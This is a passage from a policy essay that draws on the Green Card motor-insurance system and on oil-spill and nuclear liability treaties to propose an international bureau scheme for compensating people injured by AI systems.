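The Green Card system works on the principle "pay first, contest later", according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Green Card system no longer an obstacle to Bulgaria’s accession*. Bulgarian insurers contested the grounds for claims from abroad instead of paying them, and ran up debts of €10 million.

The Council put the Bulgarian bureau under monitoring. The dispute also complicated Bulgaria's plan to adopt the euro. The Ministry of Finance's *Action plan with measures to address the ERM II postcommitments*, a list of reforms linked to the exchange-rate mechanism that countries join before adopting the euro, included closer supervision of the bureau's finances by December 2022. The problem continued past that deadline. Parliament eventually passed a law that made insurers repay foreign claims even if they considered the damage unproven. According to Bulgarian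 National Radio, the dispute could otherwise have kept Bulgaria out of the eurozone.

According to NBBMI, the Bulgarian bureau, the Council's general assembly voted unanimously on 5 June 2025 to end the monitoring.

Late interest of 12 percent and the prospect of arbitration were evidently not enough to make the insurers pay promptly. Bulgaria had an unusually strong reason to settle because it wanted to join a currency union, and members of an AI scheme may not have a comparable reason. The scheme should require each member to write "pay first" into national law before admission, so that its insurers can't dispute the rule when the first large bill arrives.

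Suspension is the Council's strongest penalty. The Council suspended the bureau for Serbia and Montenegro from January 2000 to November 2001 and monitored it after readmission. In 2005 the Council's management committee extended the monitoring by four years. The bureau challenged the decision before the general assembly and lost.

### Suspensions, an exit and Brexit

Four bureaux have left or lost their place in the system since 2021, while the United Kingdom has stayed in.

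| Country | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Left on 31 December 2021 | The Swiss and Bulgarian bureaux announced the exit without giving one |
| Russia and Belarus | Agreements with bureaux in the European Economic Area and Switzerland ended on 31 May 2023; the Council suspended both from 30 June | Sanctions, and the risk that payments would fail |
| Iran | The Council suspended it from 1 January 2024 | Banking sanctions blocked repayments |
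| United Kingdom | Stayed in after Brexit | — |

NBI & NGF's *Israel* describes how a country's exit affects drivers. Cards that granted cover in Israel became invalid there on 1 January 2022, and foreign drivers have since had to buy border insurance. Israeli drivers entering Switzerland must also buy it.

NBI & NGF's *Russia and Belarus* (2023) describes the same result for those two countries. The Russian insurers' association attributed its suspension to "sanctions reasons", according to Interfax's *Russian Green Cards will stop working on June 30* (2023). A director of the Finnish bureau said in Finance Finland's *Finnish motor liability insurance no longer valid for travel to Russia* that the war and the sanctions had increased the risk of disruption to payments and travel. Ghetu's *Russian motor insurers respond to the Green Card system sanctions* (2023) reports that Russia and Belarus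 soon set up their own "Blue Card", which took effect between them on 2 September.

Iran is the clearest case of a member failing to pay. In Iran News' *Iran Suspended from Green Card Convention Due to Banking Restrictions*, the head of the country's insurance regulator gives the example of an Iranian lorry driver who causes a fatal accident in Turkey. The Turkish bureau compensates the victim's family and bills the Iranian bureau, which can't send the money because of banking sanctions. Iran has since moved its bureau from the regulator to the private sector, but the regulator accepts that other members first need to see that direct bank transfers work.

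The documented reason for these suspensions was difficulty in moving money, or the fear of it, not a refusal to pay. The UN recommendation would not have helped Iran, because under it governments promise only to let money out of their own countries. It does not cover foreign sanctions that stop a transfer on the way.

Governments already restrict trade in AI with rival countries, so a Chinese bureau that wanted to repay a French one might find that no bank would handle the transfer. An AI scheme should therefore require each member to deposit some money in advance in a country where the other members can get to it. Such a deposit from Iran would have paid at least some of Turkey's bills.

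A bureau can remain a member after its country leaves a political union, as Britain's did after Brexit. MIB is still a signatory of the multilateral agreement, which is a contract between insurers, and British drivers need no card in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, or in Andorra, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, Serbia or Switzerland. But Britain lost the arrangements that rest on EU directives, so a British tourist injured in Spain can no longer expect to claim through a representative at home.

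An AI scheme should also copy the rule on claims that are outstanding when a member leaves. A bureau that withdraws from the multilateral agreement remains liable for every accident up to the end of its 12 months' notice, however late the claim arrives. The patient in Lyon learned of his tumour eight months after the scan, so some AI claims would arrive long after a bureau had left. A deposit that the bureau could recover only after several years would make its commitment to pay more credible.

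### Why countries guarantee one another's drivers

Under the plate method, bureaux guarantee each other's vehicles "on a full reciprocity basis". The Swiss totals for 2024 were almost equal, but Wernli's breakdown by country is less even.

| Country | Claims its vehicles caused in Switzerland | Accidents there caused by Swiss and Liechtenstein vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| France | 4,534 | 3,549 |
| Germany | 2,886 | 1,907 |
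| Italy | 2,068 | 3,993 |
| All others | 3,473 | 2,858 |
| Total | 12,961 | 12,307 |

Swiss vehicles cause nearly twice as many accidents in Italy as Italian vehicles cause in Switzerland. If the two bureaux dealt only with each other, the Swiss bureau might be tempted to pay Italian bills slowly. But a bureau that loses its membership loses it for every country, so slow payment in Italy would put Swiss drivers' access to France and Germany at risk. A group can last without balanced traffic between every pair of members, as long as each member has many drivers who need to go abroad.

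The totals leave out the size of the claims, so payments may be less balanced than accident numbers. The system doesn't depend on exact balance, though, because the home bureau pays only when no insurer does.

### What the United States would gain

The leading AI companies are mostly American, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Even in a scheme based on deployers, an American bureau would guarantee compensation for far more harm abroad than foreign bureaux would for harm in the United States.

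Suppose American AI systems cause €500 million of insured injuries abroad each year, and American insurers collect €625 million in premiums to cover them. If the insurers fail to pay 2 percent of the claims, the American bureau has to pay €10 million, or 1.6 percent of the premiums. Foreign systems injure far fewer Americans, causing perhaps €20 million of harm, so the foreign bureaux would pay only €400,000 at the same default rate.

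On these figures, the United States would give up about €9.6 million a year. In return, American companies would get a single policy that worked in every member country, and American insurers would get most of the premiums. A government could reasonably think this was a good bargain even if no foreign companies deployed AI in its country.

If one faulty model caused a disaster with €5 billion of injuries and the insurers could pay only half, the bureau would owe the other €2.5 billion, equal to four years of premiums. No private bureau would promise that without support, and Congress would have to decide whether American taxpayers should help pay for injuries in Lyon. An American bureau would probably insist on a limit for each event, with losses above it covered by further layers of compensation like those for nuclear accidents.

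A home state might also join because, without a shared scheme, each country could require its own policy, representative and deposit, as European countries did with border insurance for cars until the 1950s.

### Cover as the price of access

Countries that import AI need not wait for the United States or China to join. The UN recommendation lets a country require a driver without a valid Green Card to buy border insurance or a local policy, or to pay into a guarantee scheme. Since 1996, motorists from countries outside the Green Card system have been able to buy border insurance in the European Economic Area together with a Green Card valid for up to a year. Victims then benefit from the bureaux' money and procedures even though the driver's own country has made no commitment.

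An AI version would require a deployer whose home country has no bureau to buy a policy from an insurer in a member country. That country's bureau would guarantee the policy throughout the group. If an American company bought its cover in Germany and its chatbot injured someone in Lyon, the French bureau would settle the claim without having to collect money from the United States. It would bill the German insurer, and the German bureau would pay if the insurer did not.

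A country can therefore use access to its market in place of reciprocity if it has something the company wants. This works best for companies that sell to hospitals, because a hospital can ask for the certificate and refuse to buy without one. It works poorly for a free website run by a company with no office or paying customers in the country. A small country also has little bargaining power, since a company may leave rather than buy an expensive policy to serve a few thousand users.

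The American government might see such a rule as a barrier to trade. In August 2025, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Countries could reduce this risk by imposing the same duty on their own deployers and leaving insurers to set the price, but they couldn't remove it, because most of the companies that paid would still be American.

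### Treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents

Governments have used treaties to deal with two other kinds of cross-border harm. Unlike the motor agreements, these treaties specify who is liable and for how much.

| | Oil spills from tankers | Nuclear accidents, under the Paris and Brussels conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Liable party | The ship's registered owner, without proof of fault | The reactor's operator, without proof of fault |
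| Limit | About 90 million SDR for the largest ships; 203 million with the main fund; 750 million with a supplementary fund | Layers of at least €700 million, €500 million and €300 million |
| Who pays | The owner's insurer, then companies that receive oil by sea | The operator's insurer, then its home state, then the member states together |
| Major countries outside | United States; China, apart from Hong Kong, is outside the funds | United States, China, Russia and Japan |

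(The SDR is an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund, worth a little more than a euro.)

The absence of large countries does not always matter. The United States has its own oil spill law and fund, and the international funds work without it. Two rules make this possible, and both would suit AI.

Under the 1992 oil spill liability convention, a member country must make sure that any tanker using its ports with more than 2,000 tonnes of oil on board is insured, even if the ship flies the flag of a country that has not joined. The compensation funds charge companies in member countries that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, so importing countries can pay for spills without help from the countries that export the oil or register the ships. A levy on AI revenue earned in member countries would work in much the same way.

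Fixed limits on compensation are the weakness of the oil treaties. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the main fund at first paid only 15 percent of each accepted loss because it expected claims to exceed its limit. States agreed on the supplementary fund in 2003, but many members of the main fund have never joined it.

Treaties also take time. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England in 1967, but the first international compensation fund did not begin work until 1978. Private contracts again came before public law, as tanker owners and oil companies filled much of the gap with two voluntary agreements, TOVALOP and CRISTAL, which compensated victims until 1997.

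The nuclear conventions are a poorer model. Tran explains that they send all claims to the operator, usually in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Victims across the border then have to claim abroad, which a bureau exists to prevent. Until the late 1980s, members of the Paris convention and of the separate Vienna convention had no duty to compensate each other's victims. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers abroad who lost their crops and livestock.

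The nuclear system's limits are also hard for poorer countries to meet. Tran points out that the Paris system's first layer alone could exclude a country with a small insurance market. The Vienna convention instead lets states set their own limits, which leaves some victims with less protection.

### Tran's doubts about cooperation

In a January 2026 study of cross-border AI harm, Tran examines what could persuade states to build a shared system. The study covers simple harms that can be put right quickly and three harder kinds: nuclear accidents, which are fairly simple but have effects that last for decades; financial crashes, which are complex and need action within days; and environmental damage, which is complex and slow.

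According to Tran, states cooperate most readily when a complex danger is sudden and no country can manage it alone, as with a financial crash. They cooperate least when harm builds slowly and each government can hope others will deal with it. AI can cause all four kinds of harm, so no single precedent fits it.

Tran sees four features worth borrowing, each with a drawback. Strict liability makes claims easier but may discourage innovation. Compensation funds help victims who can't trace the source of the harm but may leave the public subsidising private profit. Sending every claim to one party is simple but could ruin a small deployer. Sharing risk between countries strengthens the whole system, but geopolitical rivalry makes it hard to arrange.

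Tran worries most about the rivalry between the United States and China. Each has a reason to protect its lead and let other countries bear the harm, and neither trusts the other enough to negotiate easily over liability. Tran also expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident, and over whether a country with hardly any AI industry should help pay for the mistakes of a country with a huge one.

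These doubts are convincing for a worldwide treaty with common limits and a shared fund, but less so for a bureau scheme, in which a Spanish bureau guarantees Spanish deployers and owes nothing for American ones. The scheme also does not need both the United States and China at the start. The Green Card has operated without either for more than seventy years.

For poorer countries, Tran's example of vaccine compensation is more useful than the nuclear one. During the pandemic, the global vaccine programme Covax supported a scheme that compensated people for serious side effects without requiring them to prove fault. The scheme reached countries with weak courts and little insurance. An AI group could admit such countries as receiving members, paying for their claims offices out of its levy and requiring no guarantee from them. This would cost the richer members something, but much less than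 giving full membership to a country whose insurers couldn't meet a guarantee call.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security could give a bureau scheme some political support. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

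If signatories also sent their alerts to a bureau, it could start looking for victims who didn't know that an AI system had harmed them. The reported promises don't include compensation, though, so an insurer would still have to commit to paying claims.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is very little time to agree on oversight of a technology that the main powers are competing to develop. The 1949 motor recommendation was far less ambitious, yet the first Green Card took another four years.

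The appeal would be more useful to future victims if it produced a short recommendation like that one. It would ask governments to recognise a bureau, require its insurers to finance it, accept foreign certificates and allow cross-border payments. The UN Economic Commission for Europe could draft the text. China isn't a member of the commission. The United States is, but members would be free to ignore the recommendation, as the United States has ignored the Green Card.

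The Paris Call is the better starting point of the two because a few governments and companies have already signed it. It would still need insurers and a promise to pay.

### The smallest workable group

Two countries are enough to sign a bureau agreement, but one between only France and Ireland would mostly benefit France. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all serve much of Europe through Irish companies, so the Irish bureau would guarantee many claims in France and receive little in return.

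France, Germany and Ireland could probably make the scheme work. France and Germany together have about 150 million people, too many for a large AI company to give up. They also have some of the world's biggest insurers. All three countries use Rome II and are adopting the same product liability rules. They pay in euros, so sanctions are unlikely to interrupt repayments.

The scheme would also need Ireland for a legal reason. EU law generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the member state where its provider is established, and in 2023 the Court of Justice applied this principle against Austrian rules that covered Google's Irish company. Ireland could require companies established there to insure, while France would probably struggle to impose a general duty to insure on the provider of a chatbot run from Dublin.

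The group would begin with physical injuries from medical AI. Its members would share the cost of guaranteeing large multinational providers according to where those companies earn their revenue, since Ireland could not cover it alone. If the 300 misread scans left a €60 million bill that no insurer could pay, it would cost about €11 per person if Ireland paid alone, but less than €0.40 per person if the three countries shared it.

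They would also need about €60 million in cash to pay victims while waiting for money from insurers. That sum is manageable. The Swiss motor bureau, which serves a country of nine million people, held CHF 68.2 million in assets at the end of 2025.

The Irish government's best reason to agree would be that hospitals in France and Germany would otherwise require every supplier to hold separate local policies. A single Irish policy accepted in both countries would make Dublin a more attractive base for AI companies and bring premiums to insurers there.

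Britain and Canada would be natural candidates to join next. Britain has experience guaranteeing motor claims across the EU's border, and Canada has signed the Paris Call. American companies could meanwhile buy cover from insurers in member countries. Once those companies were paying enough in premiums to European insurers, American insurers would have a good reason to ask Washington to recognise a bureau of their own.
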